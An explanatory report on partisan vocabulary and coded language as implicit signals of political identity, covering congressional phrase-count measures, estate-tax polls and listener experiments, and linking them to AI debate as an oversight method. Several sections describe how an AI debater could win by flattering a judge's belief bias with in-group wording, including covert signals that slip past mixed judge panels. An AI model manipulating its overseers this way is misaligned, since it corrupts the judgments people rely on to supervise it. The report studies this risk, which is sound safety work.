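# Partisan vocabulary and coded language as implicit signals of group identity

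## How a word can identify its speaker, and why this matters for AI debate

Partisan vocabulary means words and phrases that one political party's speakers use much more often than the other's. Coded language is a narrower term for wording that sounds ordinary to most people but carries a further message to some. Either can show which side a speaker belongs to, even if the speaker never names it. Much of the research comes from the United States, where the two main parties often use different names for the same policy. This also matters for AI safety, because one proposed way of supervising advanced AI systems has two of them argue before a judge, who may favour the system that sounds like the judge's own side.

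### One tax, two names

A news report could say "The bill would abolish the estate tax next year" or "The bill would abolish the death tax next year." Both terms refer to the federal tax on property that a person leaves at death, so a reader learns the same thing about the bill from either sentence.

According to Chicago Booth's *How to Talk Like a Democrat (or a Republican)*, Republicans in Congress say "death tax" where Democrats say "estate tax". A reader who knows this will guess that a writer who uses "death tax" is a Republican, or at least spends time among people who talk like Republicans. "Estate tax" is a weaker hint, since lawyers and tax officials of all political views use it too.

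A word is diagnostic when it shifts the odds that its speaker belongs to a given group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Republican writers call the tax on estates the "death tax" in 60 of every 100 mentions and Democratic writers do so in 15, and that both write "estate tax" the rest of the time. Republicans are then four times as likely to use "death tax", so a reader who started at even odds should move to four to one that the writer is a Republican. "Estate tax" would shift the same reader only to about two to one in favour of a Democrat (85 against 40). A second phrase with the same four-to-one ratio would raise the odds to sixteen to one if the two phrases were independent, but they seldom are, because a writer who has picked up one of a party's phrases has probably picked up others. A reader who already knows that the writer is a Republican senator learns nothing about the writer's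 party from these phrases.

Wording therefore does several things at once. It states a fact, here that the bill would abolish a tax. It can also change people's opinion of what it describes, which researchers call a framing effect. And it can be an identity signal, which is any part of a message that reveals the sender's group to the receiver, whether or not the sender intends it to.

Ipsos' *United States Tax Policy* (2017), an online poll of about 1,010 American adults for National Public Radio, tested how changing one word affected agreement with a statement. It asked 507 people whether "the estate tax should be abolished" and 503 others whether "the death tax should be abolished". Agreement was 65% with the first wording and 76% with the second. Ipsos put the uncertainty at five points either way for each group, so the gap is probably real, but its exact size is unclear.

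Agreement rose more among Democrats, from 51% to 71%, than among Republicans, from 81% to 83%, although the share of Republicans who agreed strongly rose from 37% to 46%. These subgroups are small, so the figures are rough. Still, if Democrats had heard "death tax" mainly as the other party's phrase, we would expect their agreement to have fallen. The most likely explanation for the rise is that a survey question has no visible speaker for the phrase to identify, so it could affect little besides opinions of the tax.

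In ordinary political talk, words come from a speaker, which makes their effects hard to separate. "Death tax" names the levy, makes it sound worse, and suggests that the speaker is a Republican. It also wrongly implies that everyone who dies will owe the tax (in the same poll, only half the respondents accepted that it affects less than 1% of people who inherit). If a Republican reader finishes an article about the "death tax" more convinced than before, the word may have turned her against the tax, or it may have led her to trust the writer as a fellow Republican. Her final opinion would not show which.

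Researchers can partly separate what a word signals about its writer's identity from its other effects. They can ask readers about the writer instead of the tax. They can also tell readers the writer's party beforehand, so that the word adds no information about identity and any remaining effect must have another cause. It helps to use pairs of phrases that differ as little as possible. Chicago Booth also lists "tax reform", which Republicans say, and "tax breaks for the rich", which Democrats say. This pair is harder to interpret because the second phrase makes a claim about who gains, and a reader who reacts differently to the two may be reacting to that claim.

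### Open claims and incidental signals

A speaker who begins "As a conservative, I..." makes an explicit identity claim. Listeners can believe it, doubt it or set it aside, and an editor who wants to keep the speaker's politics out of the text can cut the clause. An implicit signal involves no separate statement that listeners can judge or an editor can cut. If the signal is the speaker's name for a tax, the editor has to change that name to remove it.

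*Inside the echo chamber* (2024), a study of misinformation on Twitter, similarly distinguishes explicit from implicit signalling. It measures explicit signalling by users' first- and third-person group pronouns ("we", "they") and implicit signalling by their hashtags, on the theory that a shared hashtag aligns a user with others without the user stating membership.

Explicitly disclosing one's politics can make collaboration less productive. In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026), people wrote moderation notes alone and in teams, and expert raters scored how much more helpful the joint notes were. The average gain was 0.76 when teammates did not know each other's politics and 0.16 when they did. The drop appeared in ratings by both Democrats and Republicans. The experiment suggests that knowing someone's side changes how people deal with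 that person's work, though it tested collaboration between writers and did not directly measure how an audience treats a speaker.

A phrase can implicitly signal a speaker's party whether the speaker chose it deliberately or uses it out of habit. Business Insider's *Republicans say 'death tax' while Democrats say 'estate tax'* recounts a memo in which the Republican pollster Frank Luntz advised, "If you want to kill the estate tax, call it a death tax." Luntz wanted the framing effect, but the memo circulated widely among Republicans in Washington, and the more of them took his advice, the more the phrase identified its users as Republicans. Most people who say "death tax" today have presumably never seen the memo and say it because the people around them do. A listener can't tell whether a speaker chose the phrase deliberately, but doesn't need to know that to guess the speaker's party.

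The effect of a signal also depends on who receives it. A listener's in-group is their own political side, and their out-group is the opposing side. An overt signal of identity is one that both members and non-members of a group recognise, while a covert signal is one that members recognise more often than others do. *Evolution of Cooperation Via Covert Signaling* (2015) offers one explanation for covert signals, using a theoretical model in which people should signal an identity more subtly when signalling it openly would probably damage their relationships and that damage would hurt them badly.

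Overt does not mean explicit. "Death tax" is implicit, since the speaker claims no party, and yet it is fairly overt, since followers of politics on both sides know whose phrase it is. (The moderation experiment uses "covert" in another sense, for teams in which nobody disclosed their politics at all.)

### How AI debate is supposed to work

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people responsible for them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it. Two AI systems, the debaters, each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each debater only for winning.

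In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Experimenters have more often assigned them opposing answers, so that one must defend a wrong answer and the experimenter can see whether the judge recognizes it as wrong. The judge was originally meant to be human, but later experiments have also used AI models.

Irving and colleagues based the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They illustrated it with a photograph that the debaters can see and the judge cannot. The honest debater says it shows a cat, and that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar, who has to argue that it shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. If it were grass, there would be more green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. There is none, so the liar needs another explanation. The honest debater keeps pressing until the dispute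 comes down to a single pixel, then reveals it, so the judge can decide without seeing the whole photograph.

To state this mathematically, let *H* be a judge who can make only quick checks, and let *H(q, x, y)* equal 1 if the judge accepts statement *x* about question *q* after hearing rebuttal *y*. The statement holds up if *H(q, x, y)* = 1 for every possible *y*. The judge cannot hear every rebuttal, but a strong opponent will pick the most damaging one, and a statement that survives it would have survived the rest. Each extra round adds further replies and counter-replies. Irving and colleagues showed that with enough rounds and perfect play, such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent, a judge who only checks proposed answers can settle problems in NP, which is presumably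 a much smaller class. Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy and did not expect real systems to come near it.

"AI safety via debate" reports one machine experiment, which used images of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six randomly chosen pixels named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the six pixels, the judge picked the right digit 88.9% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the debaters had no synonyms to choose between that could signal a party, and the judge had no party loyalty that could affect its decision.

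Even on questions of fact, arguing for the truth can stop being an advantage. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano identified in 2020. The problem arises when the debater on the wrong side makes an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater cannot find a short reply.

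### Questions with no answer key

"Should Congress abolish the estate tax?" is partly a question of fact and partly one of value. The debaters can dispute how many families pay and how much money the tax raises, and a judge can look both up. But once they have traced their disagreement back to whether parents have a right to pass on everything they own, the judge has no fact to check. The judge has to accept or reject the premise, and sympathy for the debater who puts it forward can influence that decision.

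Irving and colleagues granted that a person could trust debate to settle questions about cats and dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions, where the judge may start from a mistaken moral sentiment and refuse to give it up. They also worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes, and thought it likely that the best debaters would learn to influence that bias. The mathematics does not rule this out, because it takes *H* as given. If a judge accepts arguments more readily in the vocabulary of her own party, using that vocabulary helps a debater win, whether or not the debater is honest.

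Such an error would also be hard to find. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) points out that developers who had a source of truth would train their models on it directly. Debate is for cases where they have none, so they cannot measure whether the verdict was right. The same essay warns that an AI system might learn to put policy arguments in "coded racial language to sound more convincing". It could do this without any intent to deceive, because a system that learns from human approval may have no standard of truth apart from what people reward, and it will learn whatever wording they reward.

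The essay treats debate as amplifying a judge's existing tendencies. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points out the bias could end up giving unbiased verdicts, while one who enjoys having a prejudice confirmed could do worse than with no debate at all. The main reply to worries about partisan wording relies on the first kind of judge, because the opposing debater has a strong incentive to point the wording out. How well this works presumably depends on the signal. Most judges would understand the complaint that "death tax" is a party's phrase, but a debater who complains about a signal the judge doesn't recognize may just sound paranoid.

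Some questions of value can also be tested. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a podcast interview, Irving suggested looking for one part of the answer that people can agree on. His example was a pair of identical résumés, one under a white-sounding name and one under a black-sounding name. People can agree that the verdict should not depend on the name without knowing whether the candidate deserves the job. The same test would work with a debater's speech written in two versions, one in each party's vocabulary. A changed verdict would show that the wording mattered, but not whether the cause was framing or identity, which is the same difficulty as with "death tax".

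Language models have since become good enough to hold such debates. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested these debates on people with strong prior beliefs, but used factual claims that experts had already checked. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used subjective questions and found that models tended to choose the side that suited the judge's described character.

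### From vocabulary to verdict

For a debater to gain from group identity through word choice alone, and to do it without alarming the other side, six things have to be true:

1. The parties differ in vocabulary, by enough that a phrase is diagnostic of its speaker's side.
2. Listeners notice the difference, including people who have never studied political language.
3. Noticing it changes how far they trust the speaker, over and above any framing effect.
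4. Some of these signals reach only the in-group, or reach it much more reliably than the out-group.
5. Language models command the vocabulary, so that they can recognise it and produce it.
6. The verdict in an AI debate moves as a result.

The first four links concern people, and there is much more evidence for them than for the last two. Even good evidence for one link may not support the next. The Ipsos poll, for instance, shows that a partisan phrase can shift opinion on a tax, but it doesn't show whether anyone would trust a speaker more for using it.

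If a debate has a single judge and the debater knows the judge's politics, an overt signal would be enough. Covert signals, which only the in-group recognizes, matter more when a panel judges the debate. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges as one remedy for belief bias. This might well help against overt signals, since a phrase that wins over the Republicans on the panel should put off the Democrats. But a covert signal could win over the Republicans without giving the Democrats anything to object to.

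## "Death tax" and "estate tax": measuring partisan phrases in Congress

Republicans adopted "death tax" within a few years in the 1990s. Over the same period, the vocabularies of the two parties in Congress diverged more broadly, and economists have since measured by how much.

### How "death tax" became a Republican phrase

Business Insider traces "death tax" to 1996 or earlier. Jack Faris, who ran the National Federation of Independent Business, had heard complaints that the levy amounted to a tax on dying. He told his staff to use the new name, and anyone who used the old one had to put a dollar into a pizza fund. House Republicans under Newt Gingrich soon adopted it. According to the 60 Plus Association, which reprinted the passage, Gates and Collins's *Wealth And Our Commonwealth*, a book that defends the tax, instead credits the association's Jim Martin with the name. Faris did not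 claim to have coined it. "Whoever the father is or was, God bless them," he told *The New York Times* in 2001.

Frank Luntz then tested both names in polls and found a ten-point difference in opposition, with 78% against the "death tax". He put the result in the appendix of his playbook for Republicans, under the heading "14 Words Never to Use". Some politicians followed his advice strictly. When Senators Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz debated the Republican tax plan on CNN in 2017, Cruz never said "estate tax".

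Luntz wanted the public to think of the estate tax as a "death tax," but the more widely people used the phrase, the less it would signal any one speaker's political identity. Gates and Collins complain that by 2000 major television networks, including CNN, were saying "death tax" too. If Democrats in Congress had also adopted the phrase, it would have kept its framing effect, but listeners could not have inferred a speaker's party from it.

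### What the name does to opinion

The Ipsos poll supports Luntz. Agreement with abolishing the tax was 11 points higher when the question called it the "death tax". The two halves of the sample had nearly the same mix of parties, so a larger share of Republicans in one half does not explain the gap. Much of the shift was among firm opponents of abolition. Among Democrats, 18% strongly disagreed with abolition when the question used "estate tax", compared with 8% when it used "death tax". KQED's *We Asked People What They Know About Taxes* concludes that the phrase may be helping Republicans win over people "across the aisle".

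Other polls suggest a smaller effect. In April 2017, the month of the Ipsos poll, Rasmussen Reports' *Voters Ready to Check Off 'Death Tax,' Many Deductions* (2017) put support for eliminating the "death tax" at 46%, with 32% against and 22% undecided. About a week later, ThinkAdvisor's *Americans to Trump* (2017) reported a poll in which 47% supported abolishing the "estate tax," with 32% against and 21% not sure. These results give no sign that the name matters, but the polls used separate samples, so their agreement could be a coincidence.

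The difference may come from undecided respondents. Ipsos let people only agree or disagree, and those with no view of the tax may well have gone by how its name sounded. The Tax Policy Center's *I was framed!* cites a University of Southern California study that fits this explanation. The study found that people bring several attractive ideals that often conflict to a tax question, and that the resulting preferences shift easily.

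People with firm views might instead react against the wording. *Resisting Framing Effects*, a study of estate-tax preferences, describes earlier research in which wording that clashed with people's prior attitude could strengthen it. The Democrats in the Ipsos poll did not react this way, perhaps because few of them had a firm attitude about the tax. Even when it was called the "estate tax", 51% of them wanted to abolish it.

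Sceptics doubt that the name "death tax" did much for the campaign to repeal the estate tax. *Framing Massively Overrated* (2014), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, quotes an argument that framing "wasn't very important" even in this case, based on an experiment in the 2002 American National Election Study. In *Public Opinion and the Push to Repeal the Estate Tax*, Birney, Graetz and Shapiro (2006) give the campaign more credit, but for much more than the name. They argue that it presented repeal as a matter of fairness, appealing both to people's principles and to their mistaken ideas of their own interest.

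Correcting mistakes about who pays the estate tax can move opinion further than renaming it. The Los Angeles Times' *People like the estate tax a whole lot more* (2019) describes a 2017 HuffPost/YouGov poll in which half the respondents were told that only estates worth more than $5 million owe anything. Of that half, 46% supported keeping the tax, compared with 27% of the other half. *Stories or Science?* (Sides, 2016) reports two survey experiments in which support also rose when people learned who might have to pay. This information was at least as persuasive as arguments from equality or fairness, and it worked mainly on conservatives and Republicans with lower incomes. The framing effect of "death tax" may therefore come partly from falsely suggesting that everyone pays the tax.

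None of these polls asked respondents to guess anyone's party. To infer a speaker's party from a phrase, researchers need to know who uses it and how often. They can find this in the speeches of Congress, which has published a nearly complete record of them since the nineteenth century.

### From phrase counts to a probability

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, used that record to ask how easily an observer could infer a member's party from their speech. They took the speeches from 1873 to 2016, deleted very common words and reduced the rest to their stems, so that "illegal immigrants" and "illegal immigration" both become "illeg immigr". They then counted every pair of neighbouring words. After they removed procedural and rare phrases, 508,352 different two-word phrases remained, which 7,732 speakers had used a total of 287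 million times.

Take one phrase and call it *j*. Let *qᴿ(j)* be the share of all phrases spoken by Republicans that are *j*, and *qᴰ(j)* the same share for Democrats. An observer who starts at even odds and hears *j* should then believe that the speaker is a Republican with probability

*ρ(j) = qᴿ(j) / (qᴿ(j) + qᴰ(j))*

A phrase that both parties use equally often gives ½, and one that only Republicans use gives 1.

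Some phrases reveal a lot and are rare, so a measure for Congress as a whole has to weight each phrase by how often people say it. Gentzkow and colleagues define the partisanship of speech as

*π = ½ Σ qᴿ(j) ρ(j) + ½ Σ qᴰ(j) (1 − ρ(j))*

where Σ means adding up over all phrases. The left half covers the case in which the speaker is a Republican, who says *j* with probability *qᴿ(j)* and whom the observer then believes to be a Republican with probability *ρ(j)*. The right half does the same for a Democrat. So *π* is the probability that the observer can expect to give to the speaker's true party after hearing a single phrase. It runs from ½, when the parties speak identically, to 1, when they have no phrase in common.

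Southerners use some phrases more than New Englanders do, whatever their party. Gentzkow and colleagues did not want to count regional speech as partisan speech, so their preferred version also lets the usage rates vary with a speaker's state, region, chamber and gender, and with whether the speaker's party holds the majority. Average partisanship in a session of Congress is the mean of *π* over everyone who spoke in it.

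To illustrate the formula with the invented numbers from the start of the report, suppose the whole vocabulary consists of "death tax" and "estate tax". Republicans say "death tax" 60% of the time, and Democrats say it 15% of the time. Then *ρ* is 0.80 for "death tax" and 0.32 for "estate tax", and *π* is about 0.61.

That number differs from the share of correct guesses, although Gentzkow and colleagues sometimes describe it as that share. An observer who always named the likelier party would correctly identify 60% of the Republicans and 85% of the Democrats, or 72.5% overall. *π* is lower because it also reflects the observer's doubt when the guess is right.

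### Why simple counting finds parties everywhere

Calculating *π* by putting the observed counts into the formula badly overstates partisanship, because Congress has far more phrases to choose from than its members can use often in any one session. Many phrases therefore turn up only a handful of times. If a phrase occurs once and the speaker happens to be a Republican, its estimated *ρ* is 1, as if the phrase were perfect evidence of party. If every phrase occurred exactly once, the estimate of *π* would be 1, its maximum, even if both parties chose phrases with the same probabilities.

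More formally, write a hat over a quantity to mark the value estimated from counts, and let E stand for the average over repeated samples. For the Republican half of the formula, each phrase contributes an error of

*qᴿ · E(ρ̂ − ρ) + Cov(q̂ᴿ − qᴿ, ρ̂ − ρ)*

The first part is small in practice, and most of the error comes from the covariance. When Republicans by chance use a phrase more than they usually would, this raises both the estimate of how Republican the phrase is and the phrase's weight in the sum. The two errors move together, so they add up over half a million phrases instead of cancelling.

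Gentzkow and colleagues deal with this in two ways. One is a leave-out estimator, which scores each speaker using values of *ρ* calculated from everyone else's speeches. A phrase that one Republican used by chance therefore does not count as evidence that this speaker talks like a Republican. The method is easy to check, but it cannot adjust for region and the other characteristics, and it does not estimate which phrases are the most partisan.

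Their preferred method, the penalised estimator, fits a model in which how often a speaker uses a phrase depends on the phrase's general popularity in that session, the speaker's characteristics, and an added term *φ* if the speaker is a Republican. The program looks for the values that best fit the counts after subtracting a penalty of *λ|φ|* for every nonzero *φ*, where *λ* sets how heavy the penalty is. If a phrase leans to one party in only a few utterances, a nonzero *φ* would improve the fit by less than the penalty, so *φ* stays at zero. "Death tax" gets a nonzero *φ* because Republicans use it again and again. Fitting so many phrases at once would take too much computing, so the researchers used an approximation that lets separate machines handle separate phrases.

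They also tested the correction by reassigning the party labels to speakers at random and running everything again. Random labels remove any real difference between the parties, so an accurate method should return ½. Simple counting returned values far above ½, and these rose and fell over the decades much as its results for the real parties did. The leave-out and penalised estimates stayed close to ½, though the leave-out estimate seems to run slightly high and the penalised one slightly low.

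### The turn in the 1990s

For more than a century, an observer would have learned little about a member's party from their vocabulary. After hearing one minute of speech in 1873–75, which contains about 33 of the phrases that Gentzkow and colleagues counted, the observer could expect to assign a probability of 54% to the speaker's true party, barely above the 50% expected from chance. The figure was 57% in 1989–90 and 73% in 2007–09.

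The parties' language moved apart mostly because Republicans and Democrats chose different words for the same topics. The divergence would have had a different source if, for example, Republicans had simply spent more time on taxes and Democrats on labour. Gentzkow and colleagues sorted phrases into 22 topics by hand and compared how much an observer could learn about a speaker's party from the topic alone and from the phrases used within it. The phrases revealed much more, and the differences within topics grew most in immigration, crime and religion. Within hours of a gunman killing 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, Democrats were calling it a "mass shooting" and Republicans were calling it "radical Islamic terrorism". This finding matters for AI debate because the question fixes the topic but the debaters choose their words.

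Some of this difference is in what the parties say, not just in the names they use. On energy in 2007–08, Republicans talked about "American energy" and Democrats about "oil companies", and a debater who swapped one phrase for the other would be making a different point. The phrases that the measure picks out in recent years include "death tax" and "estate tax", but it is unknown how much of the total comes from pairs like this, which are two names for the same thing.

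A phrase's link to a party can also change. Republicans used "minimum wage" more than Democrats did in 1987–88 (37 versus 19 uses per 100,000 phrases), but it later became a strong sign of a Democrat. "American people" leaned Democratic in 2007–08 and Republican in 2015–16. "Job creator" was partisan only for the short time Congress was arguing about it. Lists of partisan phrases therefore go out of date, and a listener or language model that relies on an old one will misread some speakers.

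Jensen, Kaplan and colleagues (2012) had earlier reached a different conclusion from the same kind of record. Their index, which adds up how strongly each phrase correlates with party, also rose in recent years, but it had been just as high or higher in the distant past. When Gentzkow and colleagues reran it on the original data with randomly assigned parties, it should have fallen to zero. Instead it stayed far above zero and drifted downward through the early decades, as the real series did. This happens because the index adds up absolute values, and a correlation computed from a few utterances is almost never exactly zero, so chance can only raise the total. The result gives good reason to doubt the index's high values for the nineteenth century, but it doesn't overturn the recent rise. A 2018 measure of partisanship in the British House of Commons, by Peterson and Spirling, has the same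 problem, since it showed changing partisanship even in invented data with no party differences.

*Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches* (Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün, 2022) analyses 614,613 Senate speeches from 1981 to 2017 using a model that was not given senators' party affiliations. The model sorts the vocabulary into 25 topics and places each senator on a single scale, chosen so that senators at opposite ends use different terms for the same topic. If wording were unrelated to party, Republicans and Democrats would be mixed along the scale.

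In Hofmarcher and colleagues' model, there was no clear gap between the speeches of the typical Republican and the typical Democrat through the 1980s. One opened in the Congress that began in 1991, grew quickly, peaked around 2010 and then narrowed slightly. The model was not given party labels, so it could not mistake accidental links between phrases and labels for partisanship. This makes it a useful check on the work of Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, but not a full replication, because it used speeches from a database they had prepared.

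What happened in the early 1990s is harder to establish. Gentzkow and colleagues point to the 1994 election, when Gingrich's Republicans won the House on a platform called the Contract with America. Luntz helped write it, using focus groups whose members turned dials to rate each phrase as they heard it. Republican candidates also received a memo that year titled "Language: A Key Mechanism of Control". Phrases from the Contract became much more partisan in the next Congress, and their partisanship kept growing even as members used them less.

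Democrats tried to copy the method, and both parties set up groups to coordinate their language. Live television from the floor began in the House in 1979 and the Senate in 1986, too early to have set off the change, but it made a well-tested phrase more valuable. The timing fits this explanation well but does not prove it, and Gentzkow and colleagues say they cannot settle the cause.

By the usual measure, the parties voted about as differently in the late nineteenth century as they do now. Their voting grew more alike until the middle of the twentieth century, then began to diverge about forty years before their language did. Members who vote more conservatively use more Republican phrases, but within a party the correlation is weak, at about 0.13. Vocabulary predicts a member's party much better than it predicts how far left or right the member is within that party.

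### What two phrases can give away

The figure is only 73% because it describes an average minute of speech, and most of what members say is common to both parties. The rise since the 1990s came from a small minority of phrases; even phrases more partisan than 99% of the vocabulary barely changed.

Those few phrases can reveal a great deal. In 2007–08, by the estimates of Gentzkow and colleagues, Republicans used "illeg immigr" 34 times per 100,000 phrases and Democrats 7 times. An observer who started at even odds and heard it once should therefore believe that the speaker is a Republican with probability 34 / (34 + 7), or 83%. For "tax increas" the rates were 87 and 20. If the two phrases are independent, their odds multiply:

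*(34 / 7) × (87 / 20) ≈ 21*

Odds of 21 to 1 are a probability of about 95%. The observer can infer the speaker's party with more confidence from these four words than from a minute of ordinary speech.

At 33 phrases a minute, a Republican who spoke at the average rates would say "tax increas" about once in 35 minutes and "illeg immigr" about once in an hour and a half. Both would occur by chance in only about one minute in 3,000, but a speaker who wants listeners to know which side she is on can put them in the same sentence. Average rates are therefore a poor guide to how much a deliberate speaker could reveal, and an AI system trained to win debates would be closer to the deliberate speaker than to the average one.

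Assuming that phrases are independent can mislead badly when they tend to occur together. In the list of the most partisan phrases for 2007–08, "outer continent" (32 uses against 8) and "continent shelf" (33 against 8) are separate entries. Multiplying their ratios gives odds of more than 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. But a member who says "outer continental shelf" has used both phrases by naming one thing, so the probability should be about 80%.

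Gentzkow and colleagues also assume that phrases are independent when they extend their estimate from single phrases to a minute of speech, which they simulate by drawing 33 phrases from the model one by one. Real speakers stay on a subject and repeat themselves, so a listener who heard an actual minute would probably guess the speaker's party correctly somewhat less than 73% of the time.

Phrase counts also ignore how a speaker uses a phrase. A Democrat who says that Republicans are scaring people with talk of "tax increases" adds one to the Democratic count for that phrase without sounding like a Republican. When President Trump promised in 2017 to end the "estate tax, sometimes known as the 'death tax'", he added one use of each name. The rates also describe how members talked when they had no reason to pose as the other side. If Democrats start saying "illegal immigration" to pass for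 Republicans, the probability that someone using the phrase is a Republican falls below 83%, and an observer who keeps using the old rates will overestimate it.

All of these figures assume an observer who knows every usage rate. They don't show whether ordinary listeners pick up nearly as much.

### Outside Congress: newspapers and online forums

Gentzkow and Shapiro showed in a 2010 study of newspapers that partisan phrases have spread well beyond the people who coined them. They scored a paper's political slant by how closely its wording resembled that of each party in Congress. According to Taddy (2010), in *Multinomial Inverse Regression for Text Analysis*, they took the speeches of 529 members from 2005 and 2006 and kept the 1,000 phrases of two or three words whose use differed most by party. They scored each text by adding up how often it uses each phrase, weighted by how closely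 the phrase tracks a member's politics. One measure of those politics was George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the member's district or state. "Clean drinking water" and "Medicaid cuts" leaned strongly Democratic, and "temporary worker program" leaned Republican.

Choosing phrases by their observed differences between the parties can pick up phrases that differ only by chance, a problem that also makes simple counts unreliable. It does less harm here because the phrases are chosen from congressional speech and then used to score newspapers. A phrase that looked Republican by chance in 2005 should be no more common in conservative newspapers than in others, so it adds noise to the score without biasing it. The newspaper study suggests that readers encounter the parties' vocabularies in ordinary news, where no speaker has stated a party.

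Counting phrases cannot detect a word that both sides use equally often but understand differently. In *When Words Divide*, Yitzchak, Lavie and Rabinovich (2026) looked for such words on Reddit. They collected nearly 5 million posts and comments from 2008 to 2023 in two left-leaning and two right-leaning political forums. They tagged 850 political words by side, so that "radicals" on the right and "radicals" on the left became separate items. They then trained a program that represents each item as a list of numbers based on the words that appear around it. The distance between a word's two lists (one minus the cosine of the angle between them) measures how differently the two sides use it.

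"Radicals" was among the words whose meanings differed most between left and right, with a score of 0.42. Its nearest neighbours in meaning included "Marxists" and "leftists" on the right, and "reactionaries" and "antigovernment" on the left. The right used "lockdown" much like "mandates" and "draconian", while the left used it much like "distancing" and "precautions". "Wars" meant nearly the same to both sides, with a score of 0.14.

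The researchers divided the fifteen years into 11 periods and tested each word for a steady trend. The two sides' usage diverged for 119 words and converged for only 5, while 566 words showed no significant trend and the rest were too rare to follow throughout. Chance alone should produce around 35 apparent trends in that many tests, split about evenly between divergence and convergence, so it is unlikely to explain the 119 and 5 observed.

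A fault in the method that affected all words alike could still produce such a lopsided result. The right-leaning forums supplied about ten times as much text as the left-leaning ones, and the amounts varied greatly from year to year. Yitzchak and colleagues say their results hold up despite the imbalance, but they do not report repeating the analysis with randomly assigned sides, the test that exposed the problem in the congressional counts. People who post in party forums are also more committed than most voters.

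If the finding holds, replacing "death tax" with "estate tax" throughout a text would not remove every sign of its author's political side. Both parties use the word "radicals", for example, but when a writer uses it to mean Marxists, the words around it give a clue to the writer's side.

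## Can listeners tell a speaker's party from ordinary words?

Ordinary listeners have to learn each party's vocabulary by hearing people talk, whereas the ideal observer in the congressional phrase measure already knows it. Learning it this way is harder for parties than for many other groups. A visitor to Pittsburgh soon works out that "yinz" is local for "you guys" because they know where the speakers are. But listeners usually don't know a stranger's party, so they may attribute an unusual word to the speaker's age or region instead.

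Sloman, Oppenheimer and DeDeo (2021), in *Can we detect conditioned variation in political speech?*, tested whether people learn the parties' vocabularies anyway.

### What a word means and who uses it

A listener who hears a politician say "monetary" might guess the politician's party from the word's meaning, if she thinks one party is more concerned with money. Sloman and colleagues call this relying on the word's sense. She might also guess from usage, because Republicans in the House of Representatives say "monetary" more than Democrats do, while Democrats say "financial" more. The two words mean nearly the same thing, so a listener who relied only on sense would make the same guess after hearing either.

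Debaters can signal more conveniently through usage than through sense. Someone already talking about money can often choose between "financial" and "monetary" without changing the argument, but signalling through sense would mean changing the subject.

To find out which party uses each word more, Sloman and colleagues analyzed what members of the House said between 2012 and 2017. After they removed members' names, common prepositions and similar words, about 13.5 million words remained, of which 16,218 were distinct. They divided each word's share of Republican speech by its share of Democratic speech and took the logarithm. The result, called the log-odds, is zero if both parties use the word equally often, positive if Republicans use it more, and negative if Democrats do. They also added one to each party's count for every word to avoid dividing by zero when a party never said it.

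This is a form of simple counting, which exaggerates differences between the parties. It assigns every word to a party, 8,345 to the Republicans and 7,873 to the Democrats, including rare words that probably lean one way by chance.

As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation with the presidential and vice-presidential debates of the 2012 and 2016 elections, including the primaries. For the 2,408 words that occur in both the House and the debates, the two sets of log-odds had a correlation of 0.33, and 59% of the words favoured the same party in both, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was highest for strongly partisan words. A listener who knew the parties' vocabularies well from television could therefore still be wrong about which party favours many words in the House.

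### Four experiments

Sloman and colleagues recruited American adults through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Democrats outnumbered Republicans in every sample. An answer was correct if it matched the party that the word leaned towards, so guessing would score 50%.

| Study | People analysed | Task | Control for meaning | Accuracy | Republican words | Democratic words |
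|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 147 | Rate 75 single words | None | 58.6% | 59.7% | 57.5% |
| 2 | 96 | Choose a word from each of 87 pairs | Pairs matched by software | 52.0% | 50.4% | 53.7% |
| 3a | 174 | Rate one word from each of 25 pairs | Synonyms matched by hand | 53% | 55% | 52% |
| 3b | 170 | Rate five lists of five words | Same synonyms as 3a | 57.2% | 64.7% | 49.8% |

Study 1 used words that were both strongly partisan and common. For each word, participants guessed the speaker's party on a scale from 1 (almost certainly a Democrat) to 6 (almost certainly a Republican). Republican words averaged 3.81 and Democratic words 3.30, on either side of the 3.5 midpoint. Of the 147 participants, 127 did better than chance, but the average participant got only about 44 of the 75 words right. They could have relied on the words' meanings to make their guesses.

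For Study 2, a program looked for pairs of words, one Republican and one Democratic, that tend to appear near the same other words in House speeches. Half the participants chose the word in each pair that a Republican was more likely to say, and the other half chose the word a Democrat was more likely to say. They were right 52% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. The pairing only partly controlled for meaning, because opposites also tend to appear near the same words. For example, the program matched "evening" with "morning" and "good" with "bad".

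The researchers matched the words for Study 3 by hand. They started with the 1,421 words that leaned toward the same party in both the House and the debates, then searched thesauruses for familiar synonyms that leaned toward the other party. This gave 26 pairs, such as "discussion" (Democratic) and "conversation" (Republican). They dropped "fear" and "terror" after raters judged that neither could naturally replace the other in most contexts.

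In Study 3a, participants rated one word from each pair and were right 53% of the time. Other people who rated the same 50 words would probably also score slightly above chance, but accuracy varied so much from word to word that a different set of synonyms might well show no effect.

Study 3b grouped the same words into lists of five, with every word in a list leaning towards the same party. Participants imagined overhearing a list and then rated the speaker. Accuracy rose to 57%, which suggests that weak cues add up. But real speakers mix words that lean both ways, so the cues in ordinary speech would partly cancel out.

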